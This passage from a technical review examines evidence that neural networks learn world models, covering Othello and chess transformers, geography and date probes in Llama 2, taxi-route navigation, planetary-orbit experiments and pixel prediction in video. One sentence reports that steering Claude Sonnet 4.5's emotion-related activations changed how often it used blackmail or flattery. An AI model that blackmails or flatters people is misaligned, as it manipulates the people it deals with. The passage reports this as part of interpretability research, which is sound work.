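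Suppose an activation is high whenever a square holds one of "my" discs. A high value means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's turns. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse the sign of its weight every turn, which it can't do. A nonlinear probe can combine the activation with information about whose turn it is. So a probe may fail because the researchers chose a different description of the world from the one the network uses.

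The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the linear probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also achieved nearly perfect edits.

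Nanda and colleagues could also decode which discs the latest move had flipped. Removing this information about a flipped disc usually changed the predicted moves accordingly, though less reliably than editing the network's representation of the board. The network therefore represents something about how the board changes, as well as its current state.

The network probably uses some shortcuts as well as the board. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the first one where the probes got the whole board right, and this became more common towards the end. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so knowing which squares are empty may be nearly enough. Editing the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network probably still uses the board there too.

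### Seven language models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All of them predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time after training on the full set of random games. Earlier training on ordinary text didn't help much and often made the models worse at Othello.

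This confirms that many kinds of transformer can learn to predict legal moves. It is less clear whether they all contain a board, because Yuan and Søgaard didn't probe the models for the contents of the squares or edit those contents. They looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into another's, and found cosine similarities between 69% and 97% after the mapping. They regard this as stronger evidence for a shared model of the board than the earlier probes. But the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games such models still made illegal predictions 24% to 38% of the time. Two models could have similar activations because both encode how far the game has progressed, or because they make the same mistakes, so this comparison can't replace a direct test for a board.

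### Chess between human players

Most data that people care about come from people with habits and goals, though random games are convenient for testing. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, notes that Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human games, and suspected that the set of games was too small. Karvonen therefore trained transformers on 16 million chess games from Lichess to predict the next character of records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger transformer had 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting.

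A linear probe of the chess network identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this representation of the board, Karvonen chose a piece the network was about to move, subtracted that piece's vector from the activations and sampled new moves. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 41% to 92%. The unedited share was low mainly because the network kept moving the missing piece. The edit also made other pawns less distinct in the probe's output, so the evidence that the network uses its board representation is good, but less clean than the evidence from Othello.

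Karvonen also looked for the players' skill, which is part of the state of a human game. A probe told players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen then subtracted the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games, and added the difference to the network's activations while it played.

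| Starting position | Win rate, no change | Win rate, skill added | Win rate, skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen's explanation for the second row is that 20 random moves look like the work of weak players, so the network predicts more weak play. The network could play better, but it was predicting what such players would do next, so its win rate underestimated what it had learned about chess. The same could be true of a language model that continues a badly written argument.

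### Places and dates in Llama 2

In language models, researchers can look for facts that are easy to check, such as the locations of cities. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, the names of nearly 40,000 places. They fitted a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's activations at the last token of the name. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of places it had not been fitted on. Similar probes explained 84% of the variance in the years when historical figures died, but only 36% of the variance in the coordinates of locations within New York City.

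Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a probe could produce a rough map even if the model only represented which country each place was in, because the probe could learn each country's coordinates and put every place near its country's centre. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training data. The probe did worse on places in those countries but still much better than chance, and it tended to put them in the right direction from other places, though not at the right location. They call this weak evidence that the model represents positions, since it could instead represent membership in larger regions.

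Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of this could come from word associations. A static word embedding gives each word a fixed list of numbers that summarises which words tend to appear near it. Barenholtz averaged these lists over the words in each name and fitted the same kind of probe, so no network processed the name. The probe explained 50% to 59% of the variance in coordinates and 42% to 57% in years of death. In the embeddings, for example, eastern place names tended to be more similar to British spellings such as "learnt", and western ones to the names of American universities.

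Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters did much better, at about 88% for coordinates and 78% for years of death. But most of its advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Guessing the average position of each place's country would explain 96% of the variance in coordinates. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

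Another comparison used a static embedding for each Wikipedia article, so places or people that share a name had separate embeddings. These embeddings explained 79% of the variance in coordinates, and about as much of the variance in years of death as Llama 2 did. But their median error in location was 2,448 kilometres, compared with 758 kilometres for Llama 2. Barenholtz also removed from Llama 2's activations everything that country labels could linearly predict. A new probe could still partly order the places within each country, so the model contains some finer geography.

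These results weaken the claim that the transformer's layers build a map more than they weaken the claim that prediction teaches geography. Word2Vec, one of the methods Barenholtz used, also learns by prediction, using words and their neighbours as data, so even a very simple predictor can evidently learn that Lyon belongs near Marseille. The remaining question is whether a much larger predictor represents this in a form that supports more than grouping similar names.

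The same doubt applies to *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared early and late texts to find a direction for time in the outputs of commercial embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. Ranking presidential speeches along this direction put them in roughly chronological order. But speeches from the same years share topics and vocabulary, and the researchers didn't test whether a model uses the direction for anything.

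### Testing use in large models

In one case, Gurnee and Tegmark did test whether a model uses the information it represents. They found a neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model that correlated with the release dates of songs, films and books, and gave the model sentences that ended "was written in 19". Fixing the neuron's activation at different values changed which decade the model predicted. But the neuron could shift predicted dates earlier or later without being part of a timeline that relates events to one another.

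A character's feelings are part of the state of a story, and a reader often has to infer them. In more recent work described by Barenholtz, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with particular emotions, without naming the emotions. The model's activations predicted which emotion a character had, and changing the activations affected the model's own behaviour, including how often it used blackmail or flattery.

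Barenholtz used static embeddings to pick the right emotion out of twelve for similar stories written by another model. This worked 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Stories about grief share many words even if "grief" isn't among them. These shared words can explain part of the decoding but not the changes in behaviour, which Barenholtz did not include in the comparison.

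Those changes are also harder to interpret than the ones in Othello. The rules of Othello specify which moves should become legal after an edit, and the network's predictions matched them almost perfectly, but no rule specifies how much more often a desperate character should resort to blackmail. A direction that made words related to desperation more likely might change behaviour in the same way without representing anyone's state of mind. Matsutani and colleagues' test of fruit maps is closer to the Othello test, because the hidden grid determined the right answer and erasing the decoded map made the model's answers worse.

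### A board made of local rules

A network that clearly uses a representation of the board may still compute it in an untidy way. One neuron in Othello-GPT responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied. It pushes the representations of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The same rule doesn't apply elsewhere on the board, and it can be wrong because B4 or C4 may hold the other player's disc. Later layers correct the mistake.

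The same researchers found 610 neurons that each detect, with very few mistakes, arrangements of discs that make some move legal. In the later layers, the neurons that respond to only one move covered about three quarters of the 1,036 relevant arrangements. The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT is a large collection of such rules rather than a single compact procedure, though they couldn't rule out that it also contains one.

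This is a problem for the idea that training finds the shortest description of the process. A programmer could write one rule for flipping discs and apply it to every square and direction, whereas the network has learned many separate rules. But a transformer can't easily run the programmer's version. The board after 40 moves depends on which discs earlier moves flipped, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers to work this out. As Nanda and colleagues point out, updating the board one move at a time would take about one layer per move. A large set of rules that are usually right may be close to the best an eight-layer transformer can do.

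The rules describe how the network calculates the board, and the edits show that its predictions depend on the result, so the rules also don't show that the network lacks an internal board. They do affect reliability, because each rule can fail separately, and a rule for an unusual arrangement will have had little training.

### Fractured representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, by Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), argues more broadly that badly organised networks can produce good outputs. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture by taking the position of a pixel and outputting its colour. Researchers can also draw every neuron's activation as a picture, which lets them see how the network builds the final image.

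Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose pictures they liked and software produced variations on them. The researchers trained the other by the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce errors. The final pictures matched, but the pictures formed by the networks' individual neurons looked very different. The Picbreeder network was well organised, and changing its weights varied meaningful parts of the image. The trained network had what the researchers call a fractured entangled representation. It used several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept (fractured), and changing one feature also changed unrelated ones (entangled).

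Othello-GPT's separate rules for different parts of the board look like fracture, and the blurred pawns after Karvonen's edits could be a sign of entanglement or of clumsy editing. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem and that it limits how well they generalise, but their picture-drawing networks are only an analogy for language models. A network that draws one picture trains on the entire picture and never gets a new input, so nothing penalises a disorganised solution. Othello-GPT constantly gets new positions, which should favour rules that it can reuse.

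*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the concern in terms of interventions: two representations can give the same outputs on all the observed data and still respond differently when someone changes them. This makes the unreachable Othello boards a particularly useful test, since they take the network outside its training data. The network passed that test for single-disc changes, but it may still fail after larger ones.

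### Which claims the findings support

The four claims about world models need different evidence, and these experiments mostly address the first two.

| Finding | State can be decoded | Network uses the state | Coherent across situations | Predicts effects of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board in Othello-GPT | yes | yes | partly | one move at a time |
| Board in the chess network | yes | mostly | little evidence | one move at a time |
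| Players' skill in chess | yes | yes | little evidence | no |
| Places in Llama 2 | mainly the country | little evidence | weak | no |
| Dates in Llama 2 | mainly the century | in one test | weak | no |
| Emotions in Claude | yes | yes, but imprecisely | little evidence | no |

A probe can score high on individual squares even if the board as a whole is often incoherent. If it reads each of 64 squares correctly 99.6% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole board right only 77% of the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, which would raise this figure but concentrate the errors where a stable board matters most. The experiments also don't test coherence directly, because they compare the board read from each record with the true board, not with boards read from other records that lead to the same position.

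The game networks predict the effects of actions in a limited sense. When someone adds a legal move to the record, the board encoded in the activations changes to match. This is more convincing for networks trained on random games than on human ones, because they have seen bad moves as often as good ones. But planning requires looking several moves ahead, and Yuan and Søgaard's models did much worse when they had to generate two moves in a row. For models trained on all the random games, the error rate rose from less than 0.1% to between 3% and 6%. If the errors had only added up over two moves, the rate would have stayed below 0.2%, so the models must have handled the second move differently from an ordinary next move.

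## Behavioural tests on routes, board games and orbits

Researchers can also test a network for a world model without looking inside it, by comparing its predictions in different situations. The simplest test counts how often its top prediction is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this test is useless. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns, and may choose any column that isn't full. The game ends when the grid is full, so the state is just the number of discs in each column. A program that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but on a grid with 1,000 rows, its next move is legal in more than 99% of states.

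The chain rule's guarantee about longer sequences holds only if next-token predictions are exact. Two boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a column fills up on one of them, and a test of single moves rarely reaches that point.

### Tests that look further ahead

Vafa and colleagues based their own tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about processes with a finite number of states and fixed rules about which tokens may come next. In the most compact description of such a process, two sequences lead to different states if and only if some continuation is legal after one and illegal after the other. Causal states are distinguished in the same way, but by the probability of continuations instead of their legality. Suppose a driver can go north from either of two street corners, but can go north twice from only one of them. It then takes a continuation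 of two moves, "north, north", to tell the corners apart.

The compression test checks whether a network treats two sequences alike when they lead to the same state. The researchers pick two such sequences and have the network generate 30 continuations of one. The network passes only if it also gives every token in those continuations a probability above 1% when they follow the other sequence.

The distinction test uses pairs of sequences that lead to different states. Some continuations, such as "north, north", are valid after one sequence but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts where they are valid and rejects where they are not. Precision is the share of the distinctions the network makes that are correct.

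### Taxi routes in Manhattan

For their main experiment, the researchers used taxi records and a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One set of routes contained shortest paths, another contained shortest paths after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks. They trained transformers to predict the next token in these routes. The transformer trained on shortest paths found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

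| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low scores for shortest paths come partly from a mismatch between the tests and the data. The tests score a model against every turn the streets allow, but the data contain only turns on a shortest path. A perfect predictor of these data would give most other legal turns a probability of zero, so it would also have low recall. In the data with traffic, earlier turns also indicate which streets are slow, so a perfect predictor could correctly predict different routes from the same corner depending on the turns that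 led there.

Neither explanation fits the random walks well, because they include all kinds of legal turns. The network trained on them distinguished states almost perfectly but failed half the compression tests. It passed all of them when the researchers compared only the next turn, so the inconsistencies appeared further along the route. Detkov and Thomson's networks had a similar weakness, since they learned individual transitions without connecting them.

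A single inconsistent turn is enough to fail a compression test, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half of the network's map is wrong. If the 30 continuations contain about 1,000 turns in total and inconsistencies occur independently, a network that is inconsistent on only 7 turns in 10,000 will fail half of the time. The result also depends on the 1% threshold, although Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models with adversarial sequences instead, to avoid what it calls sensitive threshold parameters.

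The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They had it generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of points, and about 20% of the routes were invalid. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added an imaginary one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. They then drew a map from valid routes with random errors added at the same rate, and it was much closer to the real one. Occasional random errors by a network with the correct map therefore can't fully explain the network's mistakes.

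### Detours

An inconsistent map matters most when a driver has to leave the planned route. The researchers tested this by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. They did not close any streets, although Quanta Magazine reported that they did. The table gives the share of routes that still reached the destination legally.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
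|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The figures for 1% understate the effect of a detour. The average shortest-path sequence had about 40 tokens, so only about a third of these routes would have included one. Since 31% failed, nearly every route with a detour must have failed.

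The random-walk network, by contrast, still succeeded 97% of the time when half of its turns were random, although MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail. The network failed half of the compression tests, but this had little effect on its driving, so its high distinction scores were a better guide to its performance.

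The network trained on random walks also had far more training data than the one trained on shortest paths, 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million, and was larger. But the network trained on routes with traffic was just as large, with 1.5 billion parameters, and had 1.7 billion tokens, and it did worst with detours. The variety of the routes therefore probably mattered more than their number, because a network trained only on efficient routes has no examples of what to do after a wrong turn.

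### Othello games and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. These scores are direct evidence that the model represents the board coherently, which the earlier probes and interventions had not provided. When they replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones, it still completed 97% of games without an illegal move.

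The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27, and completed only 5% of games in the same test. Expert players avoid bad moves, so some of its low recall may again come from predicting the data correctly. But it couldn't continue legally after an unusual move, which is a real failure. Vafa suggests in MIT's article that random games help because they include bad moves that champions wouldn't make. The championship network also had far fewer games to learn from, so this comparison is less informative than the one between taxi networks.

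One test gave language models clues about how three people were seated. The state was the set of arrangements the clues allowed. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it judged five further clues consistently in only 21% of cases. The eight models tested scored between 8% and 53% on this measure of consistency.

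The scoring is again strict. A model that judges each clue correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, will give matching answers on all five clues only about 21% of the time. GPT-4's score could therefore reflect frequent reasoning mistakes rather than a stable but wrong picture of the seats. The tested models also date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger.

### Learning new tasks from a few examples

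A network may have learned about a board but make little use of this knowledge when it learns something new. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues introduced a test for this, called an inductive bias probe. It uses the network's outputs instead of the activations used by the probes in earlier sections. The researchers give every state a random label of 0 or 1, and each sequence takes the label of the state it leads to. They fine-tune the network on 100 labelled examples and then check its answers for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels, starting each time from the original network.

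If a network learns in terms of the state, two sequences that lead to the same state should get the same answer after every round of fine-tuning. Sequences that lead to different states should often get different answers, since their labels are unrelated. The researchers score these two properties separately. A network that answered 1 to everything would get a perfect score on the first property and fail on the second.

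They tested five kinds of network on Othello and on a walker moving along a line of five positions. They used only Othello openings that were reorderings of the same ten moves, so that a network couldn't recognise identical boards by checking which moves had occurred. The table compares networks that started from random weights with ones that had already learned to predict moves. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the network did no better than an uninformative one.

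| Network | Line, same state | Line, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
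| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

Learning to predict moves clearly helped on the line, particularly for the four networks other than the transformer, which carry forward a fixed-size memory. In Othello, it made most networks treat equal boards more alike, but it also made every network confuse different boards more often. The transformer improved on neither measure. Even so, all five networks' top predictions were legal Othello moves at least 99% of the time.

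The scores depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning. With 10 labelled examples instead of 100, the transformer scored 0.86 for equal Othello boards and 0.36 for different ones. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. A single pair of scores is therefore weak evidence of how much of the board a network has learned.

Predicting random labels is also an unusual task, because similar boards have unrelated answers. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the same networks on three ordinary questions about the board, such as whether there are more black discs than white ones. Learning to predict moves first helped every network on all three questions. The transformer's accuracy on the disc-colour question rose from 75% to 96%. So it had learned something useful about the board, even though its scores on the random tasks did not improve.

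Vafa and colleagues report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 between scores on the inductive bias probe and performance on these questions, but they omit the signs. The three correlations for accuracy, recalculated from the paper's tables, are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with better combined scores on the probe did worse on the questions. Much of this negative correlation comes from one untrained network with an extreme score, but the data still don't show that the probe predicts how well a network will learn a useful task.

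### Merging states that allow the same moves

If a network uses next-token coarsening, it should more often confuse two boards when they allow the same next moves. All five networks did this. The transformer's score for telling Othello boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. For Mamba, the scores were 0.49 and 0.73. The differences were smaller on the line, where the transformer scored 0.63 and 0.71.

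In another experiment, a Mamba network fine-tuned to output the whole Othello board often produced boards that had wrong discs but allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real board. The network seemed to recover the parts of the board that determine the legal next moves better than the rest.

These results fit next-token coarsening, but similarity could also explain some of them. Boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common, and a network may give them similar answers just because of those shared discs. On the line, the three middle positions allow the same moves and are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for pairs of positions that allow different moves. Comparing same-move pairs with different-move pairs that are equally similar would separate the two explanations.

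### A network trained on orbits

In the best-known experiment in the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits would also learn a general law that explains them. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things.

The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, with positions recorded either every week or every six months. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, which were used as tokens. A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

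The transformer's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. Planets don't move far between observations, so assuming that each one stays put is also fairly accurate. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times lower than with that assumption one step ahead, and about 1,000 times lower 100 steps ahead.

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives its size as

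F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The force points towards the star. For the eight planets of our own solar system, the transformer received the correct force at 1% of the points and had to predict the rest. Many of its predicted forces had the wrong size or direction.

In a larger test, the model learned to predict the size of the force from about 9,000 simulated systems. The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions for five samples of other systems. The five formulas all differed, and none resembled Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance between the bodies. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the right formula for all five samples.

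Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this, because symbolic regression always returns a formula. If the predictions were just inaccurate, it could also return a different odd formula for each sample. The experiment shows that the fine-tuned predictions don't follow Newton's law, but not that the network contains five other laws.

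They also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, orbits with the size of the force at 10 of 450 points, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models' predictions for the other points were mostly poor and didn't follow Newton's law either, though the law would have appeared many times in their training data. Training on written statements of a law evidently doesn't ensure that a model applies it to unlabelled numbers. This test used only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

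### Whether an orbit reveals a planet's mass

Part of the task may have been impossible. A planet's acceleration is its force divided by its mass, so its own mass cancels out:

a = F / m₁ = G m₂ / r².

A heavy planet and a light one that start in the same place at the same speed therefore follow the same orbit. The size and period of the orbit reveal the star's mass, but not the planet's. A real planet also pulls on its star and on other planets, which could reveal its mass. But according to the paper's appendices, the simulation ignored the forces between planets and treated the star's motion as negligible.

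Because the planets' masses varied by a factor of 10,000, even a perfect model of the orbits could be wrong about the force by a factor of thousands if it had no other information. The method that found Newton's law received the masses directly, so comparing it with the transformer wasn't fair. The main inductive bias probe for orbits has the same problem. It used invented quantities that depended on the planet's mass, and it tested the network on orbits for which it had seen no answers.

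Vafa and colleagues did address this in the test of force sizes by including the correct force at two points of every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. If F₁ is the force at distance r₁, the force at any other distance r on the same orbit is F₁r₁²/r². A network that had learned the inverse-square rule could use this formula without being given either mass, although it would need to retain the two forces supplied for each orbit.

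The test on our solar system avoids the problem better. The researchers scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. The network only had to get the forces' direction and relative size right, and it still did badly.

They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies then move visibly around their common centre of mass, and the lighter one moves further, so the positions do contain information about both masses. The results were nearly the same, with the formula F ∝ m₁/eʳ. But each sequence had about 500 weekly observations, which cover less than ten years, and the bodies were so light that many hardly moved in that time. For example, two bodies with a combined mass of 0.01 Suns, ten times as far apart as the Earth and the Sun, take over 300 years to orbit each other. This makes the masses hard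 to infer from binned positions. The missing masses can therefore explain some of the poor results, but probably not the wrong directions.

### Reading the network without retraining it

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning a network to test it can erase knowledge of physics that it had before. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the network's weights, using a linear probe to predict the force from the network's activations. The probe recovered the inverse-square relationship, with correlations above 0.90 even on systems outside the range of the training data. Methods that adapted the network could reduce the correlation to about 0.05.

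They found that fine-tuning made the deeper layers discard speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and rely on constants such as mass. The data may have contributed to this, because the force varies by a factor of only a few along a typical orbit but by many thousands between orbits. A network can therefore lower its loss most by getting the overall level of force right for each orbit, even if it ignores how the force changes within the orbit.

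Full fine-tuning doesn't always do this damage. In a simulation of turbulent gas, it recovered the internal energy about as well as the best frozen network did, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.83. In a simulation of a supernova, it gave fairly accurate answers even though the original network had failed to learn the dynamics. Fine-tuning can therefore hide what a network had already learned, or teach it something new that researchers mistake for earlier knowledge.

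A weakness of linear probes is that they may be able to predict force even if the network never calculates it, because force depends on distance and the network may represent distance well. Internò and colleagues also test what information a trained network contains, while Vafa and colleagues test what it uses when it learns a new task. Both results would be right if the network contained the information but ordinary fine-tuning failed to use it.

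### Binned coordinates, noise and long histories

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way Vafa and colleagues' network received its data. The bins start out like unrelated words, so the network has to learn that bin 3,500 is close to bin 3,501 and far from bin 10. Liu and colleagues examined the network's embeddings and found that the best linear map from embeddings to positions had an R² of only 0.86. On this map, a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud.

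In small experiments, using fewer bins made the positions easier to learn but the predictions less precise. The original network predicted orbits well despite a poor linear map, so it must have represented positions better in some other way.

Bins also make the force difficult to calculate from nearby points. A bin's width is about 1.4% of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. In a week, the Sun's gravity changes the Earth's step from one observation to the next by about one bin. At Neptune's distance, the change is about a thousandth of a bin, so rounding hides it. A network can detect it only by combining many observations, which favours fitting a curve to the whole history.

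Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network continuous coordinates, but small errors accumulated in long rollouts until planets fell into the sun or flew away. They reduced this accumulation by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from imperfect inputs. With this change, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of training data they tried.

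The network still didn't represent forces precisely until they shortened its context, the stretch of history it can use. The reason for trying a context of two points comes from Newton's equations. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. A network that is given only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to the acceleration to predict the next one accurately.

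| Context | Force (R² of a linear probe) | Shape of the ellipse (R² of a linear probe) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 points | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 points, the network represented the length, width and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly and predicted future positions better. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

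The success with two points depends on the star having the same gravitational strength in all of Liu and colleagues' orbits, so that a planet's position alone determines its acceleration. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied by a factor of ten, so two positions would be compatible with many different accelerations, and the network would need at least a third point to infer the mass. Liu and colleagues describe short context as a general assumption that recent events matter most, but they chose two points because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Their result shows that a suitable restriction can lead a transformer to represent forces, but not that learning to predict would lead it to do so without the researchers' help.

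In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and the long context but added physics to the training objective. Their transformer had to predict quantities such as a planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as the planet's next position. This improved the transformer's forecasts of the orbit, even though it didn't use the angular-momentum output to generate them. They also found that a network can output a physical quantity more accurately without its long forecasts becoming more reliable. For that, the quantity has to affect how the network predicts the next position.

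### Ellipses as a world model

A network that fits ellipses may still have a world model. The state of a planet orbiting a known star consists of its position and velocity. We can also describe this state by the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, the planet's place on it and the direction of travel. We can calculate either description from the other, and either determines the entire future orbit if nothing disturbs the planet. By the definition used here, a network that tracks the ellipse and updates the planet's place on it at the right speed has a world model of these data.

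Liu and colleagues reply that prediction is necessary but not sufficient, because a world model should capture the mechanism that generates the data. They speculate that only such a model can generalise to very different situations. If a passing object suddenly changed a planet's velocity, a model based on forces would need only the new position and velocity to continue. A model that fits an ellipse to the last 100 points would make wrong predictions until it had seen enough of the new orbit, because most of those points would at first come from the old one. A second large planet would cause a more lasting problem for the ellipse model, because the orbit would no longer be an exact ellipse.

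But Liu and colleagues' force-based network was trained on only one strength of gravity, and it can't detect from two points that a new star is heavier. A network given a long history could in principle infer this from how fast the planet moves along its ellipse. Which network generalises better therefore depends on what changes between training and testing.

Neither kind of disturbance occurs in the training data, so using forces instead of an ellipse would not reduce a network's loss. The ellipse is also more accurate on these data, which makes it the better solution to the problem the researchers set. This is evidence against the strong claim that good prediction leads a network to learn the underlying mechanism, but it's compatible with the weaker claim that good prediction leads to some accurate representation of the state.

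But fitting ellipses can't fully explain the failure in Vafa and colleagues' experiment. The force on a planet always points towards its star, so anyone who knows both positions can find the force's direction without Newton's law. A network with a good Keplerian model should have learned this from a few examples. The fine-tuned network's wrong directions suggest that it represented positions poorly, or that fine-tuning failed to use what it had learned about them.

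## Images and video: predicting pixels or predicting representations

Vafa and colleagues could turn a planet's position into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. This doesn't work for a whole frame of video, because no network can list a probability for every possible frame. Even a small colour frame of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, the number of possible frames has more than 118,000 digits. Much of the detail in a video is also unpredictable. In a film of a tree on a windy day, a viewer can predict that the leaves will flutter, but not where each leaf will be a second later.

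### Filling in missing patches

A masked autoencoder learns by filling in missing parts of an image or video. For video, the training program cuts the clip into small blocks, each a few pixels wide and a few frames long, and hides most of them. An encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers. A decoder receives these lists and a placeholder marking the position of each hidden block, and predicts the hidden blocks' pixel values. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and true values. After training, researchers usually discard the decoder and use the encoder for other tasks. VideoMAE and its successor VideoMAE-v2 work this way.

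Squared error causes trouble when several answers are possible. Suppose a ball hits a post and is equally likely to bounce left or right. Some pixels on the left will be white (1) if the ball goes left and black (0) if it goes right. If the network predicts a brightness of q for one of them, its expected squared error is

½(1 − q)² + ½q²,

which is lowest at q = ½. The same is true of the matching pixels on the right, so the best prediction shows two grey balls. This never happens in the data. A sharp white ball on one side would be a realistic prediction, but its expected error in these pixels is 1/2, compared with 1/4 for the grey ones. With many possible futures instead of two, the faint balls merge into a blur.

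A blurred prediction still contains some information, since the grey balls show the two places where the ball could be. But the prediction would be the same if two balls appeared half the time and none otherwise, because averaging each pixel separately loses the information about which pixels occur together.

### Sampling one future

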